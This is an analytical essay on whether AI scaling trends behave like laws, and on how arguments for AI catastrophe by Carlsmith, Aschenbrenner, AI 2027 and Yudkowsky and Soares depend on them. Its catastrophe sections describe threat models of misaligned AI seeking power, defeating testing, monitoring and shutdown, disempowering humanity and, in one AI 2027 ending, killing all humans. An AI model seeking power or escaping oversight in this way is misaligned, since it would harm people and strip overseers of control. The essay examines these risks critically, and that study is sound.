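# How law-like AI scaling trends are, and what arguments for AI catastrophe can rest on them

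## How arguments for AI catastrophe use the scaling trend

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable since about 2010, largely because developers have used more and more computation to build them. Researchers call this growth scaling. It has been regular enough that people extrapolate it to forecast what later systems will be able to do. Some arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, start from such a forecast. This forecast is the scaling premise, the claim that AI will keep becoming more capable until it can cause a catastrophe.

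The premise combines four claims: that more computation lowers a model's prediction error, that lower error brings greater ability, that ability rises over calendar time, and that money, chips and research keep the process supplied. Any of these claims could be well supported even if another is not.

### Training, loss and benchmarks

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes training as a loop. The parameters start out random. The model makes a prediction, a formula scores it, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters in response, and the process repeats. A language model predicts the next piece of a text. After "the cat jumped on the", some words are much likelier than others, and the model gradually learns which. Developers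 call this first stage pretraining. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, they reward the model for successful answers or actions.

Loss is the average prediction error on text that the model has not seen. Unseen text matters because a model could do well on its training text by memorising it. For a language model the usual formula is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of pieces of text in the test and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that in fact came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. At one half the loss would be about 0.69, and at complete certainty it would be zero.

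Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that developers use to train a model. It rises with the number of parameters and the amount of training text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from these quantities.

Loss does not directly measure whether a model can write a working program or plan a fraud. To measure ability, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed method of scoring, such as MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, recounts progress on MATH in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The best models solved about 5% of the problems in 2021, 50% by the middle of 2022, and over 90% by 2024. Arguments for catastrophe rely on this kind of progress. A forecast of danger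 needs both of the claims that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish, that error falls as compute grows and that new abilities appear as error falls.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

Charts of AI progress nearly always have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent multiplying by the same factor, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary axis. The distance from 1 to 10 is therefore the same as the distance from 10 to 100.

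Aschenbrenner cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of the training compute for three OpenAI language models: about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 (2019), 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 (2020), and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023). The same estimates look like explosive growth on a linear axis and a steady climb on a logarithmic one. On a linear axis one metre tall, with the upper estimate for GPT-4 at the top, GPT-2 sits 0.1 millimetres from the bottom and GPT-3 sits 7.5 millimetres from the bottom. On a logarithmic axis with ten centimetres for every factor of ten, GPT-3 sits about 19 centimetres above GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 21 centimetres above GPT-3.

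A straight line over time on such a chart therefore means a constant rate of multiplication, which is hard to sustain. If a training run costs $100 million, one with ten times the compute costs $1 billion at the same prices, and the next tenfold increase brings the cost to $10 billion. Many charts instead plot a test score against compute. A straight line there means that each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same amount, so each additional operation adds less than the one before. These charts don't show dates, so predicting when a score will be reached requires a separate estimate of how fast developers will increase compute.

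### The first premise and its three versions

Most arguments for AI catastrophe claim that AI systems will gain abilities that would let them do enormous damage, that developers will not be able to reliably align those systems (make them pursue what people intend), and that safeguards such as testing, monitoring and shutdown will fail to contain them. The scaling premise concerns only the first claim. A chart of compute or benchmark scores has no direct bearing on whether alignment will work, and a very able system that did what people wanted would not cause this kind of disaster.

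The level of ability at which an argument says a system could cause disaster is its danger threshold. Let T be the date at which some system first crosses the threshold, and S the date at which adequate safeguards are ready. Writers on the subject make three different claims about T, often without marking the difference:

- Dangerous ability arrives eventually (T is some finite date).
- Dangerous ability arrives by a given date D (T ≤ D).
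- Dangerous ability arrives faster than safeguards can be built (T < S).

The eventual version needs the least evidence. Only a permanent ceiling below the threshold or a lasting decision not to build would refute it; a slowdown or a long plateau would not. The dated version needs much more: a rate of progress, a threshold on the same scale as that rate, and some assurance that the inputs will keep coming.

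The safeguards version compares how fast dangerous ability and safeguards develop, so a forecast of when dangerous ability will arrive is not enough to evaluate it. On this argument, arrival in 2027 would be harmless if safeguards were ready in 2026, but even arrival as late as 2090 could be fatal if safeguards took until 2100. The two dates are also linked if researchers can learn to control dangerous systems only by working with nearly dangerous ones. In that case, the time between building nearly dangerous systems and building dangerous ones may matter more than decades of earlier warning.

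### Carlsmith: a premise at 65%

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and assigned a probability to each. The first premise is that by 2070 "it will become possible and financially feasible" to build systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 65%.

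The remaining probabilities each assume that the earlier premises hold. Carlsmith gave an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. He gave 40% to the premise that systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy. He then gave 65% to some deployed systems seeking power and causing more than $1 trillion of damage, 40% to this growing into the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and 95% to that outcome being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying all the probabilities, including the first, gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps these premises onto a similar sequence, from advanced capability through misaligned power-seeking to human disempowerment.

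The premise gives a date of 2070, but the argument requires only that the systems arrive eventually. Carlsmith chose the date to remind readers that they might live to see the answer, and wrote that the main arguments "don't actually require" the systems to arrive within any particular period. Scaling trends are one of several supports for the premise. Carlsmith cites a model by Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as its anchor, extrapolates from trends in machine learning, and gives a probability of more than 65% for transformative AI by 2070. He also cites a forecasting platform and a survey of experts. Carlsmith's own 65% estimate for the premise is a judgement informed by these sources, and the report does not calculate it.

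### Aschenbrenner: straight lines to 2027

Aschenbrenner relies much more on the trend. His method in Situational Awareness is to count orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms, which achieve the same result with less compute, had been adding the equivalent of another half. Based on these trends and planned investment, his best guess was that the two would together add about five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, in the four years after GPT-4. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and letting them reason step by step.

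The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been a similar size, at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner likened it to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler, and inferred that another step of that size would probably lead to models that outperform experts with doctorates. He concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI able to do the work of an AI researcher, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, and wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph."

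Aschenbrenner's forecast requires somewhat more than the lines on his graph, which are estimates of compute and efficiency. The school ages beside them are an analogy that he calls highly imperfect. The forecast also assumes that equal increases in compute will keep producing equal advances in school level. He grants that the error bars are large, that developers could run out of training text, and that the trendlines might break.

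Aschenbrenner concentrates his forecast on this decade because he expects effective compute to grow unusually fast during it. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, and he argues that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude instead of years. Suppose someone thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 15 orders of magnitude. If developers cover ten of them in a decade, roughly his estimate for the 2020s, the chance of crossing the threshold in that decade is two in three. At the pace of Moore's law in its prime, 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, the chance would be about one in twelve. But the fast pace depends on increases in spending and chip specialisation that developers cannot repeat indefinitely, so Aschenbrenner expects progress to slow sharply after the early 2030s. He says that if AGI has not arrived by then, it may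 be a long way off.

Situational Awareness discusses the danger in a later chapter, *Superalignment*, which uses the safeguards version of the premise instead. "I am not a doomer," Aschenbrenner writes, and he considers alignment a solvable problem. He worries that AI systems will automate AI research and go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman "perhaps in less than a year." Today's main alignment method relies on people rating a model's behaviour, so it stops working once people can no longer judge what the model has done, and a year would leave little time to find a replacement.

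The straight lines describe growth at a constant rate, so they do not establish that final year, which would be an upward trend break (a lasting increase in the slope). The argument therefore uses the existing trend to predict automated research and a separate theory of accelerating research to predict what follows. A reply in Lawfare points out that if AGI takes another decade, safety research gets another decade too. That is a fair objection to the 2027 version, but it has less force against the worry about the final year, unless safety work done in advance carries over to systems that do not yet exist.

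### AI 2027: a dated scenario with two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give a scenario, with dates, in which AI takes over coding and then AI research. They describe it as informed by "trend extrapolations", wargames and expert feedback. In one of the two endings, AI kills all humans by mid-2030, according to the summary in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Replying to the charge that it relies too heavily on straight lines, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, conceded in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start."

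The supporting forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two models extrapolates the evaluation group METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In Lifland's central values, AI can complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability in March 2025, this length doubles every 4.5 months, and a superhuman coder must handle tasks that take a person ten years.

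With a working year of 2,000 hours, that is about 16 doublings. At a constant pace, they would take until spring 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they finish in spring 2028, and if each takes 10% more, in early 2039. The published model also adjusts for cost, speed and AI's own help with research. Lifland gave the constant and accelerating cases a 45% probability each and the slowing case 10%. All three cases start from the same data, so most of the eleven-year spread comes from a judgement about how the doubling time will change.

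The authors' overall forecasts in April 2025 reflected this. Lifland's median was 2030, Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, and that of three professional forecasters was 2033, with ranges extending to 2040 or past 2050. They all assumed no deliberate slowdown and no major disruption. The scenario authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later.

Since then the date has moved in both directions. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that the AI 2027 team expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s. By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder as mid-2028. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI better than the best human research teams would likely arrive in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They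 had been surprised by a METR estimate that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The milestones differ somewhat, but a forecast that moves by years within ten months is imprecise. The scenario's predictions have been more accurate than these shifts might suggest. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised the figure to about 75%.

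Even an accurate date would not settle whether catastrophe follows. AI 2027 has a second, more hopeful ending, written "starting from roughly the same premises", in which AI development slows down. AI abilities arrive on a similar schedule in both endings until the two diverge, and the outcome then depends on what people do. AI 2027 therefore needs the safeguards version of the argument as well as the dated one to reach its catastrophic ending. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also combined the two in November 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he saw a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

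### Yudkowsky and Soares: a conditional without a date

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches the most extreme conclusion of the four and depends least on a particular timeline. Its central claim, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, is that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence" using anything like current techniques, everyone will die.

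A conditional of this kind can be true whether the building happens in 2028, in 2128 or never, so evidence about scaling can do little to confirm or refute it. It becomes a warning only if someone adds that the building will happen, which is the eventual version of the premise. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that the book's case concerns what happens "at some point" if companies continue on their current path.

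The claim depends on scaling more than its lack of a date suggests, because it refers to current techniques. If today's methods permanently levelled off below superintelligence and a quite different method reached it, the claim as worded would not apply, and its defenders would have to argue separately that the new method was as dangerous.

### How certain the premise has to be

When an argument needs all its premises to be true, its probability is the product of the premises' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. The product cannot exceed the probability of the least likely premise. The middle column of the table below uses a hypothetical argument whose other premises have a combined probability of 98%. The right-hand column uses Carlsmith's five later premises, whose probabilities multiply to 7.9%.

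| Probability of the scaling premise | Conclusion if the rest is 98% | Conclusion if the rest is 7.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 88% | 7.1% |
| 65% | 64% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 0.8% |

Both columns shrink in the same proportion, but only some conclusions still hold as their authors stated them. A one-in-ten chance that AI levels off below the threshold is enough to defeat a claim that catastrophe is nearly certain. The same doubt lowers Carlsmith's figure from 7.9% to 7.1%, which will probably still alarm a reader whom 7.9% alarmed. If an argument has three equally likely premises, each must be above 98% likely to support a conclusion at 95%, but only about 46% likely to support one at 10%.

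Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this burden as long as they assert only the conditional, because they are then assuming the scaling premise and need not assign it a probability. They are confident about the later steps. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 statement that it was "obvious at this point" that humanity would not solve alignment. Anyone who concludes from the book that extinction is nearly certain, without the condition, has to assign the scaling premise a probability close to 100%.

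Multiplying the probabilities of premises has known weaknesses, several of which Carlsmith lists. People may set the later probabilities too low because they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final probability. And a catastrophe could happen in a way the premises don't cover, so the product is a lower bound. Using low-end and high-end probabilities for each premise, Carlsmith got results ranging from about 1% to about 40%.

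The table also varies the probability of the first premise while holding the others fixed, but they would probably change together. Faster scaling makes dangerous ability by 2070 more likely and leaves fewer years for alignment research, which should raise the later probabilities too. Even so, the conclusion cannot be near-certain if the first premise is doubtful, unless the same disaster could happen another way. A trend with a good record might justify 46%, but to justify 98% it would have to be much closer to a law, a regularity that holds across changed conditions and supports claims about cases not yet seen.

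## What separates a law from a trend

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the best-known distinction between laws and trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against historicism, his name for the view that social scientists should find the patterns underlying history and use them to forecast where society is going. Marxism was one of his main targets, but the argument applies to any forecast that extends a past trend into the future.

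### Popper on laws and initial conditions

Popper describes a law as a universal statement that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. A statement of a trend records only that something rose or fell in a particular place over a particular period.

Popper's example, in a passage that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces, is a law that every thread of a given structure breaks under any weight above one pound. We can't predict from this law alone that a particular thread will break, because nobody may ever hang a weight on it. We also need what Popper calls initial conditions, in this case that the thread has that structure and that someone has hung two pounds on it. Laws therefore support conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". To predict Y without the "if", a forecaster also has to know that X will happen.

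Trends arise when laws operate under conditions that persist. If those conditions change, a trend can stop or reverse even though the laws still hold. Marx described a trend towards the accumulation of means of production, and Popper replied that nobody should expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. A trend needs explaining, so it cannot justify a prediction by itself. Popper thought historicists treated their favourite trends as unconditional because they could not imagine the conditions changing. He recommended continually trying to think of circumstances in which the trend would disappear.

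Astronomers can make unconditional predictions of eclipses far ahead by combining laws with known initial conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry, Popper argued that this works over long periods only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and recurrent, meaning that little disturbs it from outside and the same motions repeat. Human society has none of these properties. History has also run only once, so nobody can test a supposed law of historical development on new cases.

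Popper also argued that discoveries strongly influence history and nobody can know them in advance, so nobody can scientifically predict the part of history that depends on them. This bears on the scaling premise because some of the expected progress would come from algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

The sociologist Eric Dunning, in *In Defense of Developmental Sociology*, replied that a forecaster can extrapolate even a trend in the growth of knowledge, with reason to think that the conditions maintaining it will last. This seems right, since a company can estimate how many patents it will file next year without knowing what will be in them. Dunning also complained that Popper overlooked trends maintained by other trends, though Popper mentions these in a parenthesis. Such trends make forecasting harder because the forecaster also has to explain the trends behind them. If growth in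 training compute depends on growth in spending, for example, a forecaster has to ask what keeps spending growing.

### Goodman on which patterns to project

Even a pattern with no exceptions can be extended in more than one way. Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". In a simplified version, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colors for emeralds first examined after 2050.

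Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions. This helps little with a new quantity, such as a score on a three-year-old AI benchmark.

Forecasters face a more ordinary version of this problem. The Hudson Institute describes a country whose economy has grown by 2% a year over a long period but by 6% a year in the last decade. An analyst could project either rate, but over the next 30 years 2% growth would multiply the economy by 1.8 and 6% growth would multiply it by 5.7. To choose between them, the analyst has to find out what is driving the growth, because more careful curve-fitting will not settle the question. Choosing among Lifland and Jurkovic's constant, accelerating and slowing forecasts for AI raises the same difficulty.

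### Laws that hold with other things equal

Few regularities outside physics are universal in Popper's sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), the laws of biology, psychology and economics seem to differ from physical laws in this respect. Many hold only ceteris paribus, or "other things being equal". PhilPapers' *ceteris paribus laws* gives the example that the price of a product rises with demand, provided supply stays constant.

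Someone could use a vague hedge to excuse any failure, but it may be impossible to list every exception. Strevens (2012) reports in *ceteris paribus hedges* that some writers have thought an exact statement would have to be infinitely long. Kowalenko's more practical proposal, in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, is that a hedged generalisation qualifies as a law if researchers can replace the hedge with definite conditions taken from the statistical model they used to interpret their data.

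In James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), lawfulness is largely a matter of degree. Woodward asks whether a generalisation is invariant, meaning that it still holds when someone intervenes to change the quantities in it. A spring stretched twice as far pulls back twice as hard, but if it is stretched much too far, it deforms and this formula fails. Within the formula's range, an engineer can use it to predict what will happen if she changes the extension. By contrast, a barometer's reading regularly drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one.

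Developers can directly test a formula that links a model's loss to its training compute, because they can set the compute and measure the loss. They can't test a trend of ability rising over time in this way, because they can't set the date. That trend holds only as long as other things, such as spending and research, keep changing over time too.

### The Titius–Bode rule

Astronomy has a well-documented case of a regularity that looked like a law and then failed. In 1766 Johann Daniel Titius published a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, and Johann Elert Bode took it up in 1772. In astronomical units (AU), where the Earth's distance is 1, the rule is

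distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵐ

where m is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury is a special case, with a distance of 0.4.

| Body | Discovery | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Known to Titius | 0.4 | 0.387 | +3.4% |
| Venus | Known to Titius | 0.7 | 0.723 | −3.2% |
| Earth | Known to Titius | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0% |
| Mars | Known to Titius | 1.6 | 1.524 | +5.0% |
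| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1.1% |
| Jupiter | Known to Titius | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | Known to Titius | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4.4% |
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.22 | +2.0% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.07 | +29% |

Uranus was a real success for the rule. A planet placed at random beyond Saturn, with equal chances for equal ratios of distance, would fall within 2% of one of the rule's positions only about one time in 17. Ceres is weaker evidence because it belongs to a belt of asteroids at many different distances. For Vesta, another large asteroid, the rule's figure is 19% too high.

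Astronomers then found Neptune almost 9 AU closer to the Sun than the rule predicted. Almost any rule will survive if its users may leave out the planets that don't fit. A defender of this one could skip Neptune, because Pluto, discovered in 1930, orbits at 39.5 AU, near the position predicted for Neptune.

The rule's weakness was visible before 1846, because its numbers came from the planets it described and no theory explained them. To match six planets, Titius chose three numbers, made an exception for Mercury and left a gap after Mars. In 1913 the astronomer Mary Blagg showed that a ratio of about 1.73 worked better than 2, once she added a correction curve. Her version matched Neptune closely, but she already knew where Neptune was. It put Pluto, then undiscovered, about 6% too far from the Sun.

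Neptune did not fit the Titius–Bode rule, but Newton's theory of gravity successfully predicted it. Uranus had been straying from its calculated orbit, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently used Newtonian mechanics to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose criticism of Popper is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that if Galle had found nothing, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt hiding the planet rather than give up Newton's theory. They could reasonably have done so because the theory had succeeded in so many other cases, a record the Titius–Bode rule lacked.

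### Radioactive decay

Radioactive decay also follows a simple formula, but this one has a derivation. Each nucleus of a radioactive isotope has a fixed probability λ of decaying per unit of time, whatever its age and whatever the other nuclei do. If N nuclei remain, then on average λN of them decay per unit of time:

dN/dt = −λN, and therefore N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number at the start. The half-life, the time in which half the nuclei decay, is ln 2 / λ. For carbon-14 it is about 5,730 years. A quarter of the carbon-14 in a sample remains after two half-lives, and about a tenth of one per cent after ten.

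Radioactive decay plots as a straight line over time on a logarithmic axis, as do many measures of AI progress, so we can't judge from straightness whether a trend will continue. The decay rate stays the same because it is a property of the nucleus, which heat, pressure and chemical reactions barely affect. The line stays straight without people spending ten times as much every few years.

Physicists also know where the formula stops working. It describes averages, so it is precise only for large numbers of nuclei. Out of a million nuclei, about 977 should remain after ten half-lives, give or take 31. After twenty half-lives the expected number is about one, and the formula can't reliably predict how many will remain. Extreme conditions can also change the decay rate. Rhenium-187 has a half-life of roughly 42 billion years in ordinary atoms but only about 33 years when stripped of all its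 electrons, because the electron the nucleus emits can settle into an empty orbit. Physicists predicted this effect before they measured it.

### Five tests for a regularity

Calling a trend a law doesn't show that it is one. People speak of Bode's law, neural scaling laws and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). The two worked examples suggest five tests that are more useful than the name.

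| Test | Titius–Bode rule | Radioactive decay |
|---|---|---|
| Range of fit: how wide a span does it cover? | Eight bodies, over a factor of 50 in distance | Many isotopes, with half-lives from fractions of a second to billions of years |
| Unseen cases: does it work on data that played no part in the fit? | Yes for Uranus and Ceres, no for Neptune | Yes, routinely |
| Stability: does it hold when conditions change? | No; the large moons of Jupiter and Uranus have regular but different spacings | Yes, apart from a few understood exceptions |
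| Explanation: does a theory account for the numbers? | No accepted theory | The curve follows from a constant probability of decay; nuclear physics accounts for much of the variation in rates |
| Known limits: can people tell in advance where it will fail? | No | Largely |

A good fit to existing data is the easiest test to pass, since a formula with enough adjustable numbers can match almost any record. Predicting new cases is harder, but how much a success shows depends on how far the new cases lie from the old ones. Titius's formula for the planets' distances from the Sun worked for Uranus, one step beyond the outermost planet he knew, but failed for Neptune, two steps beyond it.

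A regularity can pass the other tests before anyone explains it. Kepler described the planets' orbits correctly decades before Newton showed why they had that shape. An explanation can also be partial. A physicist who knows only that decay is exponential still has to measure the half-life. For a forecast far outside the data, the explanation and the known limits matter most, because they are the only grounds for believing that the regularity will still hold there.

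### Acting on a regularity that is not a law

People rely on regularities that would fail some of these tests. Engineers bend samples of steel until they crack, fit a curve to the results and use it to design bridges, with a safety margin. Economists forecast next year's tax revenue from relationships that they expect to drift. Popper accepted that trends are useful in practice. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe how AI developers compare designs on small models and expect the results to carry over to large ones, which saves them from wasting expensive training runs. Even the Titius–Bode rule was useful, because it encouraged astronomers to search the gap between Mars and Jupiter, where they found several asteroids.

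In most of these cases, the user extrapolates only slightly beyond the data, can check the result soon, and would suffer little harm from an error. A forecast that AI will cross a danger threshold may have none of these advantages. It can still justify precautions, because people can reasonably guard against a harm without a law that predicts it, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, the blogger vmasrani argues that climate forecasts deserve trust because they use physical laws, while long-range AI forecasts extend trends, which can stop at any time. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that the two differ only in degree, since both use laws and trends. Daniel has a point about the structure of the forecasts. Physics links greenhouse gases to warming but doesn't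 determine how much people will emit in 2080, so climate scientists make projections conditional on emissions. An AI forecaster can likewise say what will follow if compute keeps growing. But the comparison holds only if compute predicts AI ability nearly as dependably as greenhouse gases predict warming.

Popper's distinction does not support the blog post's further claim that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" is a nonsensical prediction. If no law guarantees that a trend will continue, none guarantees that it will stop within 50 years either. Anyone who expects it to stop has to say which of its conditions will change.

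## How training compute predicts a model's error

Of the four claims in the scaling premise, the best supported is that more computation lowers a model's error. This is because developers can test it by experiment, and they have a practical reason to do so. A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to know beforehand how big to make the model and roughly how well it will perform.

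To predict a large model's loss, developers first train a few dozen or a few hundred small models with the same design, kind of text and training method, varying only the size of the model and the amount of text. They fit a curve to the small models' losses and extend it to the amount of compute planned for the large model, which may be hundreds of times more than any of the small models used.

### The first power laws

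In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error fell with more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the error by the same percentage. Better model designs lowered the error at every data size but did not seem to change the power law's exponent, which sets how quickly error falls as data grows.

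Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Their models had up to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on up to 23 billion tokens, the words and parts of words into which developers split text. Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as a shortage of something else did not hold the model back. For compute the formula was

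L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the shape of the network hardly mattered: a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that developers with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built on this work. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

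### How Chinchilla overturned the advice

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. With ten times the compute, the model should be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of a large test collection.

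Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers gradually lower this rate during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and treated the loss partway through a long run as the loss of a shorter one. But the learning rate is still high partway through a long run, so the loss is worse than a short run could achieve with its own schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this biased the comparisons at small budgets and contributed to the advice for large ones. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend in the best achievable results bends slightly as budgets grow, so results from tiny models are a poor basis for predicting those of big ones.

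Later work pointed to other causes. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result, then removed the disagreement by correcting three things. Kaplan's count of compute left out the network's last layer, which accounts for a large share of the computation in a small model. The warm-up, the early period of training when the learning rate rises, was too long for small models. The training settings also needed tuning for each model size. Porian and colleagues found that matching the fall in the learning rate to the length of each run was not essential.

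Hoffmann and colleagues still found a power law, but they lowered the exponent for how the best model size grows with training compute from 0.73 to about 0.5. Kaplan and colleagues' higher figure depended partly on how they had trained their small models and counted the compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, trace to a 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues:

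L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Several words can reasonably follow "the cat jumped on the", and no model can know which one the writer chose.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size.
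- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training.

Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to their runs.

### From size and data to compute

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Total compute is therefore

C ≈ 6ND

With a fixed budget, a developer can have a larger model only by using less text. Replacing D with C/(6N) in the loss formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

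αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1% larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1% more text. Since both cost the same, the developer gains nothing by shifting compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half, which is why size and text should grow together. Putting N and D back into the loss formula, as Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out, leaves loss as a function of compute alone:

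L(C) = E + K × C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α+β)

and K is a constant. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the gap L − E is a straight line with slope −κ. The loss itself bends as it approaches the floor.

### What a hundredfold increase buys

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. These give a κ of about 0.154, so a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the gap between the loss and the floor (100^(−0.154) ≈ 0.49).

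With a budget of 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, N × D equals 10²¹, and the best model has 4.1 billion parameters and trains on 244 billion tokens. Limited size adds 0.22 to the loss and limited training adds 0.27, bringing it to 2.18. With a hundred times the compute, these amounts fall to 0.11 and 0.13, and the loss falls to 1.93. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean) rises from 11.4% to 14.5%.

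The fit behind these constants was faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of each dot in a chart. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, a ratio their two other methods supported. The published margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

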